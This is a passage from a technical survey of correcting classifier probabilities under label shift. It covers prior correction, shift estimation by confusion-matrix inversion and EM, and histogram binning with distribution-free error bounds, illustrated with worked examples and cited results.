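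A likelihood ratio computed from these outputs would be wrong by the same factor, coming out as 19 instead of 4. Refitting avoids this error because it starts again from the scores and labels, so "high" gets 40/230 whatever the model output before. Refitting still fails if the calibration set is too small or the calibrator has the wrong shape.

Saerens and colleagues state that their method assumes reasonably accurate source probabilities, and their experiments show why it needs them. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases per class from three medical datasets and tested them where 20% of cases were positive. Correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. But labelling every case negative would have been 80% accurate. With exact probabilities, the corrected classifier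 could not do worse than that, so the diabetes and liver networks must have produced poor probabilities.

### When the stated frequency is wrong

Suppose someone corrects the two-score detector for 10% positives when the true figure is 5%:

| Frequency used | "High" | "Low" | ECE at 5% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| 5% (the truth) | 0.174 | 0.013 | 0 |
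| 1% | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Correcting for a frequency twice the true one still removes most of the error. For a well-calibrated model, correcting for any frequency between the source frequency and the true one improves every prediction. Correcting past the true frequency can be worse than it looks from the ECE. Correcting for 1% gives about the same ECE as correcting for 10%, but it gives "high" less than a quarter of its true probability.

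If the stated frequency is $\hat q$ and the true frequency is $q$, the error in log-odds is $\operatorname{logit}(\hat q)-\operatorname{logit}(q)$. For rare classes this depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two frequencies, so confusing 0.5% with 1% produces about the same error as confusing 5% with 10%. One way to handle the uncertainty is to report a range. The rare-events procedure in the statistics package Zelig accepts a lower and an upper bound for the true frequency. With bounds of 5% and 10%, "high" would mean a probability between 0.17 and 0.31.

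### A tool that asks for the local frequency

The antibiotic-resistance models of Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues have a web application that applies this correction. A user can enter the local resistance rate, for example from the hospital's antibiogram, a table of how often its bacteria resist each drug. The application calculates a likelihood ratio for the patient from the calibrated prediction and combines it with the local rate.

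In the sweep described in the previous section, this adjustment cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06 at a resistance rate of 40%. The researchers also tested it at the real resistance rates, leaving each of the four hospital systems out of the training data in turn. The resistance rates differed less in this test than in the sweep, and the gains were smaller. In five of the 20 combinations of model and site, the site's resistance rate differed from the training data's by at least three percentage points. The adjustment reduced the ECE in four of these five, and their average ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.037. Across all 20 combinations, it reduced the ECE in 15, and the average fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

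These results are a best case because the researchers used the actual resistance rate of their test patients. A hospital would have to use last year's antibiogram, which may also cover the wrong group of patients. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* infections that ciprofloxacin could treat ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across units. The odds of resistance therefore differed by a factor of about 11, so a single hospital-wide figure would be badly wrong for some units. The application labels the adjustment experimental.

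### Using a few deployment labels

If no outside estimate of the class frequencies exists, a developer can label some deployment cases. If 10 of 200 are positive, for example, the simplest approach is to use 5% as the target frequency. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, or 0.32 in log-odds, so the two-score detector's corrected probability for a "high" score ranges from 0.13 to 0.23 within one standard error of the estimate.

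A slightly different approach is to fit the intercept directly. The developer looks for the constant $b$ that makes the average prediction on the labelled cases equal to the observed share of positives:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\bigl(\operatorname{logit}\hat p_i+b\bigr)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled cases, $\hat p_i$ is the model's original prediction for case $i$, and $y_i$ is the label. In a typical sample of 200 cases, the two-score detector gives 46 "high" scores, and $b$ is −2.94, the same as the constant from prior correction.

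The approaches differ when the source probabilities are poor. For the overconfident detector, which outputs 0.95 and 0.05, prior correction gives "high" a probability of 0.5. Fitting the intercept gives it 0.21, much closer to the true 0.174, because the average prediction has to match the deployment frequency. But it gives "low" 0.0008, when the true probability is 0.013. An intercept can correct the overall level of the predictions but not how far apart they are. Correcting that requires a second parameter, a slope, and more labels to estimate it.

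Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, propose a two-stage method for developers with many source labels and few target labels. The developer first calibrates the scores on the source data with histogram binning, using bins that hold equal numbers of examples. The developer then counts the target labels in each class and applies prior correction. This second stage doesn't require the source data, only the fitted calibrator and the source class frequencies.

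They tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 source labels, half of them positive, and 100 target labels from a population with 10% positives. They measured error as the average squared difference between the method's output for a score and the true probability for that score. This error is the sum of a calibration error and a sharpness error. The sharpness error is the information lost when binning gives different scores the same probability.

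| Method | Calibration error | Sharpness error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on the source only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Prior correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Calibrate on the target only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Two-stage method | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Prior correction alone did worse than source calibration alone because the original scores were strongly underconfident. A typical positive had a score of 0.88, although its true probability was almost 1 in the source and 0.997 in the target. Prior correction lowered the score to 0.45. Calibrating on the target alone failed because, with 100 labels, the method used only four or five bins, so the top bin mixed the positives, a tenth of all cases, with many negatives.

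Sun and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of target labels needed to bring the total error below $\varepsilon$. The number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for the two-stage method and $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for calibrating from scratch. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many target labels with the two-stage method and about 32 times as many from scratch. The two-stage method needs fewer because it uses the target labels only to estimate the class frequencies, not a whole calibration curve. It also needs enough source labels, since its error bound is of order $n_P^{-2/3}+n_Q^{-1}$ for $n_P$ source labels and $n_Q$ target labels. Methods that estimate the class frequencies from unlabelled target data, the subject of the next section, achieve the same order in $n_Q$.

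For 10% positives and a 90% guarantee, the theorem requires at least 1,370 target labels, far more than the 100 used in the simulation. Its bound also multiplies the source error by $2w_{\max}^3/w_{\min}^2$, which is about 290 in the simulation, where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest class weights. The proof therefore supports the growth rates, but the evidence that 100 labels can be enough comes from the simulation, in which label shift held exactly.

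### Why a target frequency does not determine the correction

Knowing the target frequency is not enough to determine the corrected probabilities. Tasche considers a developer who has unlabelled target data and knows what share of the cases is positive. The corrected probabilities must average to that share, but many sets do. When 5% of cases are positive, the two-score detector gives 23% of all cases a "high" score. Probabilities of 0.174 for "high" and 0.013 for "low" average to 0.05, but so do 0.10 and 0.035, or 0.05 for both. Choosing among these pairs requires an assumption about how the target differs from the source. Assuming label shift gives 0.174 and 0.013.

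Tasche compares eight methods, each with its own assumption:

- **Capped scaling** multiplies every probability by the same number and cuts off anything above 1. It assumes that the probability of a positive given the inputs has changed by the same factor everywhere.
- **Prior correction** assumes label shift.
- **Factorizable joint shift** assumes that the frequency of each combination of input and class has changed by one factor for the input times another for the class. In practice, it adds a constant to the log-odds and chooses the constant so that the average comes out right, as in the intercept fit above.
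- **Quasi moment matching**, which has five variants, requires the average to match and the AUROC to stay the same as in the source. The variants differ mainly in the shape of the curve that converts old probabilities into new ones.

Because the target has no labels, Tasche calculates the AUROC from the corrected probabilities, counting a case with probability 0.3 as 30% positive and 70% negative. The test is an invented credit-rating example with 17 grades, in which the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of borrowers over the grades changes greatly.

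| Method | Average probability | Implied AUROC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, uncorrected | 0.010 | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| Capped scaling | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Prior correction | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 0.050 | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Quasi moment matching (five variants) | 0.049–0.050 | 0.799–0.803 | 0.179–0.192 |

The last column stands in for the formulas that determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Like the square root, these formulas rise steeply for small probabilities then flatten out, so the result depends on the spread of the probabilities as well as their average. Methods that match the 5% default rate almost exactly still differ by up to 45% in this column. Tasche prefers quasi moment matching for credit risk because it gives the more cautious figures and because a constant AUROC is often plausible.

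The example cannot show which method is most accurate, since it does not specify which target borrowers default. It is also not a case of label shift, because no mixture of the source's defaulters and non-defaulters could produce the target's distribution over grades. Under label shift, prior correction of exact source probabilities would match both the average and the AUROC. The corrected average of 0.060 instead of 0.05 is therefore a useful warning. When a developer knows the target frequency and the average corrected prediction differs from it by more than chance would explain, either the source probabilities are poor or something other than the class frequencies has changed. Adding a constant until the average matches would hide the discrepancy and might leave its cause uncorrected.

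## Estimating deployment frequencies from unlabelled data

Deployment labels may arrive late or never, but unlabelled cases are usually plentiful. Under label shift, a classifier's outputs on these cases can be used to estimate the class frequencies. The two-score detector gives a "high" score to 50% of the cases in its calibration set, but to 23% in a population with 5% positives. Its true and false positive rates are the same in both, so the drop must come from a smaller share of positives.

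Most of these "high" scores are false alarms, so the 23% is not an estimate of that share. Two families of methods estimate the frequencies from the classifier's outputs, one using its error rates and the other using its predicted probabilities.

### Working back from the error rates

The method of Lipton and colleagues, black-box shift estimation, needs only the class that the classifier predicts for each case. It has three steps:

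1. Run the classifier on labelled source data held out from training. Record the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of examples with predicted class $i$ and true class $j$.
2. Run the classifier on unlabelled target data. Record $\mu_i$, the share of cases with predicted class $i$.
3. Solve the linear system $Cw=\mu$ for the class weights $w$, and multiply each weight by the source frequency of its class.

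The system follows from label shift. If class $j$ becomes $w(j)$ times as common and its inputs still look the same, then every entry $C_{ij}$ in its column grows by the factor $w(j)$. Adding up a row gives the new rate of predicted class $i$. For the two-score detector, with "high" and positives first,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w(1)\\w(0)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.23\\0.77\end{pmatrix}$$

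The solution is $w(1)=0.1$ and $w(0)=1.9$, so the estimated frequency of positives is $0.1\times0.5=5\%$. With two classes there is a shortcut. If $h$ is the share of "high" scores in the target,

$$q=\frac{h-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}=\frac{0.23-0.20}{0.60}=0.05$$

Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this estimator in 1966, in work on comparing screening tests.

The method does not need calibrated probabilities. If the detector gave 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the confusion matrix and the 23% would be the same, so the estimate would be too.

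The estimate needs enough data. With 1,000 unlabelled cases, the 23% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which becomes 2.2 points for the estimated frequency after dividing by 0.60. Error in the confusion matrix adds more uncertainty here. The calibration set has only 500 negatives, so the false positive rate of 0.20 has a standard error of 1.8 points, which contributes 2.8 points to the error of the estimate. Together the two sources give a standard error of about 3.6 points. Within one standard error of the estimate, the corrected probability for "high" ranges from 0.05 to 0.27.

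More unlabelled cases would reduce only the 2.2 points of error, so getting below 2.8 points requires more source labels. A random sample of about 37 labelled deployment cases would estimate the frequency as precisely as the 1,000 unlabelled ones.

The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If only 19% of the unlabelled cases got a "high" score, the estimated frequency would be −1.7%. Alexandari and colleagues set negative weights to zero when they use the method.

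Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow. The proof assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. They also bound the error. With $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target cases, $k$ classes and a constant $c$,

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

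with high probability. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix and measures how well the classifier tells the classes apart. With two equally common classes it is 0.5 for a perfect classifier, 0.3 for the two-score detector and 0 for a classifier that guesses. The theorem applies only if $n>80\log(n)/\sigma_{\min}^2$, which for the detector means about 8,000 source labels.

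### When the frequencies cannot be identified

With some classifiers, even unlimited data would not determine the frequencies. Suppose a classifier predicts A for 80% of class A, 20% of class B and 50% of class C, and otherwise predicts B. If it predicts A for half of the target cases, the target cases could all belong to class C, or half could belong to A and half to B. Both populations produce the same proportions of predicted classes, so no method that uses only the predicted classes can distinguish them.

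Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, state the general condition that the classes' output distributions must be linearly independent, which means that no two different mixtures of the classes give the same overall distribution of outputs. With two classes, this holds whenever positives and negatives have different output distributions. If linear independence fails, then for some populations several sets of class frequencies fit the outputs equally well.

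The condition depends on which output the method uses. If the two-score detector had been calibrated at 5% positives, both its probabilities would be below 0.5 and its predicted class would always be "negative". The confusion matrix of predicted classes would have a row of zeros, which would make it useless. But the average predicted probability would still differ between positives (0.14) and negatives (0.05). For such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest a "soft" version that replaces the counts of predicted classes with average predicted probabilities. With two classes, the denominator of the shortcut formula becomes the separation. For the detector calibrated at 50%, the soft version gives $(0.338-0.32)/0.36=5\%$, the same as before.

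No choice of model output helps if the target contains a class that was absent from the source, because the calibration set has no examples of what the model outputs for that class.

### Regularised estimation

If the confusion matrix is close to singular, small errors in it can change the estimated weights enormously. Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, limit the damage by pulling the estimate towards "no shift". They write the weights as $w=1+\theta$, so that $\theta$ is the amount of shift, and compute

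$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \|\hat C\theta-\hat b\|_2+\Delta\,\|\theta\|_2,\qquad \hat w=1+\lambda\hat\theta$$

The vector $\hat b$ is the difference between the observed rates of predicted classes and the rates expected without a shift. The penalty $\Delta$ reflects the likely error in the confusion matrix. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the estimated shift to apply. With $\lambda=0.5$, the two-score detector's weights would be 0.55 and 1.45, corresponding to 27.5% positives, instead of 0.1 and 1.9.

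For this detector, with the exact confusion matrix, the penalty leaves the estimate of 5% unchanged if $\Delta$ is below 0.3 and reduces the estimated shift to zero if $\Delta$ is above 0.3. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues chose this form of penalty because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much.

Their error bound holds for any sample size and improves on the earlier bound by a factor of $k$. In practice, they got better estimates with a penalty one hundredth of the theoretical value, and they recommend tuning the penalty.

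In experiments with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best amount of correction depended on the number of unlabelled target images. The training set had 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits were rare, and the test set had equal class frequencies. With very few target images, ignoring the estimated weights gave the most accurate classifier. Partial correction was best with 10 to 500 images, and full correction with more than 1,000. These results concern the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, not the calibration of their probabilities.

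*ELSA* (2023), which proposes another estimator, points out that regularised estimation still essentially inverts a confusion matrix. The regularisation makes the inversion more stable but uses no additional information from the classifier's outputs.

### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

Predicted probabilities contain more information than predicted classes. Saerens and colleagues, whose formula for prior correction appeared in the previous section, also proposed a way to use it when the target frequencies are unknown. Their expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from the source frequencies and repeats two steps:

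1. Apply prior correction to every unlabelled case, using the current estimate $\hat q^{(t)}$ of the target frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities. The averages are the new estimate.

In symbols, let $\hat q^{(t)}(y\mid x_i)$ be the corrected probability of class $y$ for case $x_i$. With $m$ unlabelled cases, the second step is

$$\hat q^{(t+1)}(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat q^{(t)}(y\mid x_i)$$

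For the two-score detector at 5% positives, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Frequency used | "High" | "Low" | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 33.8% |
| 2 | 33.8% | 0.671 | 0.113 | 24.2% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 0.560 | 0.074 | 18.6% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.273 | 0.023 | 8.0% |
| Limit | 5% | 0.174 | 0.013 | 5.0% |

The estimate stops changing at 5% because the corrected probabilities then average to the same frequency used to compute them. Convergence is slow for a weak classifier like this one, with each round near the end removing only about a tenth of the remaining error. A developer who stopped as soon as the estimate moved by less than half a percentage point would get 7.6%, so the stopping rule should be strict.

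EM maximises the likelihood of the unlabelled data. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this likelihood is

$$\ell(q)=\sum_{i=1}^m\log\sum_y\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x_i)$$

The inner sum is linear in the unknown frequencies $q(y)$, and the logarithm of a linear function is concave. Alexandari and colleagues conclude that the whole expression is concave, so it has no local maxima below the global one. They also show that it is bounded if every class occurs in the source. EM therefore reaches the global maximum, as would any standard method of convex optimisation. If the frequencies are not identifiable, several sets of frequencies can share the maximum likelihood.

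Unlike matrix inversion, EM never gives a negative frequency. If 19% of cases had a "high" score, matrix inversion would give −1.7%, but EM would converge to 0%.

### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the predicted probabilities as correct for the source, so miscalibration distorts the estimated frequencies. This table shows where EM converges for several versions of the two-score detector, all of which give a "high" score to the same cases:

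| Outputs for "high" and "low" | Source frequency given to EM | Result with no shift (50% positives) | Result at 5% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (calibrated) | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 (overconfident) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.65 and 0.35 (underconfident) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 (biased upwards) | 50% | 81% | 31% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 (biased upwards) | 60% | 60% | 17% |

The overconfident outputs imply a false positive rate of 5%, so EM attributes too few of the "high" scores to false positives and too many to real positives. The underconfident outputs imply a false positive rate of 35%, which is more than enough to produce 23% "high" scores even if there were no positives. Collecting more unlabelled data would not change these results.

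The error that Garg and colleagues derive for detectors of this symmetric kind is proportional to both the size of the shift and the size of the miscalibration. So over- and underconfidence cause no error in the table when there is no shift.

The biased detector is worse, because EM estimates a large shift where none exists. The detector's average output on the source is 0.6, although only half of the cases are positive. EM treats the difference as a change in class frequencies and amplifies it each round, until the estimated share of positives reaches 81%. Temperature scaling cannot remove such a bias because it has no constant for each class.

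Alexandari and colleagues propose two remedies. One, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant to each class's logit. On the source data, it would turn the biased detector's 0.9 and 0.3 into exactly 0.8 and 0.2, and EM would then converge to 5%. The other, vector scaling, also gives each class its own multiplier.

The other remedy is to use the average prediction on held-out source data, instead of the share of labels, as EM's source frequency. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, EM estimates no shift on unshifted data if and only if it uses this average. In the table's last row, the source frequency is therefore 60%, and EM correctly leaves it at 60% when there is no shift. At 5% positives, however, the result is still wrong, because using the average prediction does not calibrate the probabilities.

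### How the two families are related

Early comparisons seemed contradictory. Matrix inversion had proofs of convergence, while EM did better in experiments, but only after suitable calibration. Garg and colleagues explain both facts by showing that the methods solve the same problem. For any output $z$ that the classifier computes from the input, label shift implies

$$\sum_y p(z,y)\,w(y)=q(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

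Both families find weights that make the two sides match. Black-box shift estimation takes $z$ to be the predicted class and solves the equations directly. EM takes $z$ to be the whole vector of predicted probabilities and finds the weights that maximize the likelihood.

A confusion matrix can also serve as a calibration method. The developer replaces each prediction with the class shares among calibration cases with the same predicted class. These probabilities are calibrated but coarse, because every case with the same predicted class gets the same ones. Garg and colleagues found that maximum likelihood had about as much error with these probabilities as matrix inversion. With bias-corrected temperature scaling, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the matrix methods, depending on the shift. Its advantage therefore comes from the finer probabilities rather than the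 likelihood itself. The two-score detector has only two outputs, so the replacement loses no detail, and both methods give 5%.

Garg and colleagues prove that EM's estimate converges to the true weights if the frequencies are identifiable and the source probabilities have canonical calibration. Canonical calibration means that among all cases with the same vector of predicted probabilities, each class's frequency equals its probability in that vector. This is stricter than calibrating only the top label or each class separately, so a low top-label ECE on the source does not guarantee that EM will recover the true weights.

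They also split EM's error into two parts:

$$\|\hat w-w\|\le\frac{O_p(m^{-1/2})}{\sigma}+\frac{c\,E}{\sigma'}$$

Here $E$ is the canonical calibration error on the source and $c$ is a constant. $\sigma$ measures how sharply the likelihood is peaked at EM's limit, and $\sigma'$ measures the same at the true weights. Both are larger when the outputs are more informative about the class. The first term shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases $m$ grows, but the second does not. Finer calibration increases $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, but fitting it without raising $E$ requires more source labels.

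### Models without training frequencies

EM and prior correction both need source frequencies. A zero-shot model, which classifies inputs without having trained on labelled examples of the task, has none. Iqbal and colleagues use an implicit prior instead, the model's average prediction on unlabelled development data:

$$\tilde p(y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p(y\mid x_i)$$

They also add a small constant so that no class gets a prior of zero. If the model were calibrated on the development data, this average would equal the true class frequencies there. The development data must come from before the shift, because if they came from the deployment population, the average would already match and EM would change nothing.

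If a model is miscalibrated, EM can converge to the wrong frequencies even with the implicit prior and unlimited data. The overconfident detector's average output on the source is 0.5, so its implicit prior is exactly right, but EM converges to 20% instead of 5% because the individual predictions are wrong.

With the biased detector, the implicit prior is 60%, and EM gives positives a weight of 0.28 instead of the true 0.1. The probability for "high" falls from 0.9 to 0.55, still about three times the true 0.174. Iqbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimated frequencies got worse as calibration worsened, especially when the probabilities were underconfident, but stayed far closer to the truth than with no correction.

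They also tested the method on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over user-defined options, using five datasets resampled to simulate shifts. EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's top-label ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets on which Jev was worst calibrated. On the other three, the change was not statistically significant.

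On the financial data, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the texts were neutral. EM still helped because it has to start from the frequencies that match the model's own predictions. Starting from the true frequencies made the ECE worse than no correction. On resampled data without a shift, EM changed the ECE by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that it corrected the shift but not the model's bias.

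Calibrating on labelled data before applying EM helped much more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM alone reduced Jev's average ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while bias-corrected temperature scaling on labelled development data followed by EM reduced it to 0.071. EM, like any prior correction, also cannot raise a probability of zero, which Jev gave the correct answer in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

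### Estimators from 2026

Recent theory supports EM's reputation for tolerating some bad data. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, shows that the maximum likelihood estimate belongs to a family of robust estimators. The analysis holds for finite samples and allows a share $\lambda_0$ of the unlabelled cases to come from any other distribution. If the source probabilities are exact and the frequencies are identifiable, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

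$$c\,\|\hat q-q\|_1^2\le\lambda_0+\frac{k\log(m/k)+\xi}{m}$$

where $q$ is the vector of class frequencies among the other cases and $c$ depends on how distinct the classes are. Contamination matters little as long as $\lambda_0$ is small compared with $k\log(m/k)/m$, which is about 1.2% for two classes and 1,000 cases. A matching result holds for canonically calibrated probabilities without contamination.

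If 1% of the two-score detector's cases are corrupted files that always get a "high" score, the estimate rises from 5% to 6.3%. The theorem cannot provide such figures. With the constants in Lecestre's proof, the underlying bound is informative for two classes only above about 70 million cases. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure gains over other estimators.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose an algorithm, LEIP, and measure its gains. LEIP first counts the predicted classes among the most confident predictions, which are likely to be correct. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the class frequencies counted so far and adding the resulting top class to the count. A final pass corrects all the predictions with the finished count and reports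 the share of cases assigned to each class.

They compared LEIP with regularised estimation and EM on CIFAR-10, using 50 simulated shifts at each of several strengths. For the strongest shifts and 2,500 calibration images, the mean squared errors of the class weights, in thousandths, were:

| Calibration | Regularised estimation | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
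| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Changing the calibration method affects EM's results far more than switching from EM to LEIP does. Regularised estimation is best when the calibration method has no constants for each class and worst when it does. LEIP improves on EM by 12% with vector scaling and by 34% with bias-corrected temperature scaling, and its relative gains are larger for milder shifts. On MNIST, however, LEIP was slightly worse than EM in most tests without calibration and in all tests with temperature scaling.

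All of these errors are small compared with the shifts. Assuming no shift would give an expected error of about 4,500 on the same scale, and counting predicted classes gave 50.1. The count comes close to the true frequencies because CIFAR-10 classifiers make few mistakes. For the mildest shifts in the main comparison and 1,000 calibration images, its error was 1.41, lower than that of every other method, including LEIP at 2.12 or more. Correcting for the classifier's mistakes added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias.

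LEIP is less reliable for weak classifiers because it assumes an accurate classifier and counts only top classes. The two-score detector's confidence is 0.8 in every prediction, so LEIP's first step would count all cases and estimate 23% positives. In the final pass, a "high" score would still favour positive, with odds of $4\times0.23/0.77\approx1.2$, so the estimate would stay at 23%. EM and matrix inversion would both give 5%.

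## Reweighted binning and its distribution-free guarantees

Prior correction and the EM algorithm both rely on the source probabilities, which a developer with a limited calibration set knows only roughly. Podkopaev and Ramdas combine histogram binning with prior correction and prove a bound on the error that remains in the target. The bound is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any classifier and any data distribution, as long as the label-shift assumption is true.

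### Why the scores need bins

To calibrate a score of 0.73, a developer needs to know how often cases with exactly that score are positive. If scores vary continuously, a calibration set almost never contains the same score twice, so each score comes with a single label. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) points out that an ECE computed without bins is usually meaningless for this reason.

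Platt scaling avoids the problem by assuming that the frequencies follow a logistic curve. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that such a method cannot have a useful distribution-free guarantee. Let $h(X)$ be the recalibrated probability. The guarantee they consider is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the calibration set and a new case,

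$$\bigl|P(Y=1\mid h(X))-h(X)\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

Their theorem covers every method that always turns different scores into different probabilities, including Platt scaling and temperature scaling. For these methods, no $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows can be valid for all distributions.

The reason is that some different populations look the same in a calibration set. Suppose every case in one population has a 50% chance of being positive, whatever its score. In another, each score has a fixed label, but the positive and negative scores alternate so finely that the labels look random. The true frequency at each score in the second population is 0 or 1, so a valid interval around $h(X)$ has to reach one of these values. Since the method can't distinguish the two populations, its intervals must be just as wide in the first. Gupta and colleagues show that their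 average width in the first population is at least $0.5-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, that width is at least 0.4, so $\varepsilon$ can never be below 0.2, even with unlimited calibration data.

Binning removes the problem because many calibration examples share each bin. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a finite-sample version of the theorem. Suppose a method guarantees a small ECE with high probability for every distribution, and the inputs leave real uncertainty about the labels. Then, with high probability, its outputs for most cases take at most $n^2$ different values, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. With 1,000 examples, that limit is a million values, so the theorem allows fine bins but rules out this guarantee for smooth curves like Platt scaling's.

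### Equal-count binning

Bins of equal width can leave some bins nearly empty. Equal-count binning, also called uniform-mass binning, prevents this in three steps:

1. Sort the calibration examples by score.
2. Cut the sorted list into $M$ bins with about $n/M$ examples each.
3. Give every new case in a bin the share of positives among that bin's calibration examples.

This uses the same examples to place the cuts and to estimate the frequencies, which could in principle bias the estimates. Early proofs therefore split the calibration set in two. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that the split is unnecessary. Once the cuts are known, the examples between two cuts behave like fresh random draws from that range of scores. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error in every bin is at most

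$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/M\rfloor-1)}}$$

if the method leaves the examples at the cuts out of the averages. More bins preserve more of the differences between scores but make each estimate less certain. For $\alpha=0.1$, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, with errors of at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06.

They also compared theory with practice on a credit-default dataset, using ten bins and aiming for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability for a random case. The older proof required about 17,500 calibration examples, but 1,000 were enough in the experiment. Without splitting the data, the new proof requires 1,500 examples, and 500 were enough in the experiment.

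### Reweighting each bin

Podkopaev and Ramdas extend binning to label shift and to any number of classes:

1. Divide the classifier's possible outputs into $M$ bins.
2. In each bin $m$, compute the share $\hat\pi^P_{y,m}$ of each class $y$ among the source calibration examples.
3. Estimate the class weights $\hat w(y)$, for example from unlabelled target data as in the previous section.
4. Multiply the shares in each bin by the weights and rescale them to sum to one:

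$$\hat\pi^{(\hat w)}_{y,m}=\frac{\hat w(y)\,\hat\pi^P_{y,m}}{\sum_k\hat w(k)\,\hat\pi^P_{k,m}}$$

5. Give each new case the corrected shares of its bin.

For the two-score detector with the true weights, these steps amount to refitting the calibrator on weighted examples, and "high" again gets 0.174.

Proposition 1 in the paper justifies the fourth step. A case's bin depends only on its input, so under label shift each class lands in a given bin as often in the target as in the source. Bayes' rule then corrects a bin's true class shares in the same way as a single prediction:

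$$\pi^Q_{y,m}=w(y)\,\pi^P_{y,m}\,\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}$$

where $p(m)$ and $q(m)$ are the shares of all source and target cases that fall in the bin. Rescaling cancels the last factor, which is 0.5/0.23 for the "high" bin.

As with refitting, the classifier's own probabilities can be badly wrong. Poor scores make the bins less informative, but they don't bias the correction.

### From source error to target error

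Two errors remain in practice, because the class shares come from a finite sample and the weights are estimates. The paper's Theorem 3 limits the error in the shares. If bin $m$ has $N_m$ calibration examples and there are $K$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every bin satisfies

$$\|\hat\pi^P_m-\pi^P_m\|_1\le\frac{2}{\sqrt{N_m}}\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{M2^K}{\alpha}}$$

The left-hand side adds up the errors over all classes and cannot exceed 2. With two classes, it is twice the error in the probability of a positive.

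Theorem 4 converts this source error into a target error:

$$\|\hat\pi^{(\hat w)}_m-\pi^Q_m\|_1\le 2\kappa\,\|\hat\pi^P_m-\pi^P_m\|_1+\frac{2\max_y|\hat w(y)-w(y)|}{\min_{y:\,w(y)\ne0}w(y)}$$

The first part of the bound, the calibration term, multiplies the source error by $2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest class weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. If the class frequencies have not changed, $\kappa=1$. With two classes, $\kappa$ is the factor by which the prior odds change, so a move from 50% to 5% positives gives $\kappa=19$.

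The second part, the weight term, is the largest error in any class weight divided by the smallest nonzero weight, so the same error makes the term larger when some class has become much rarer.

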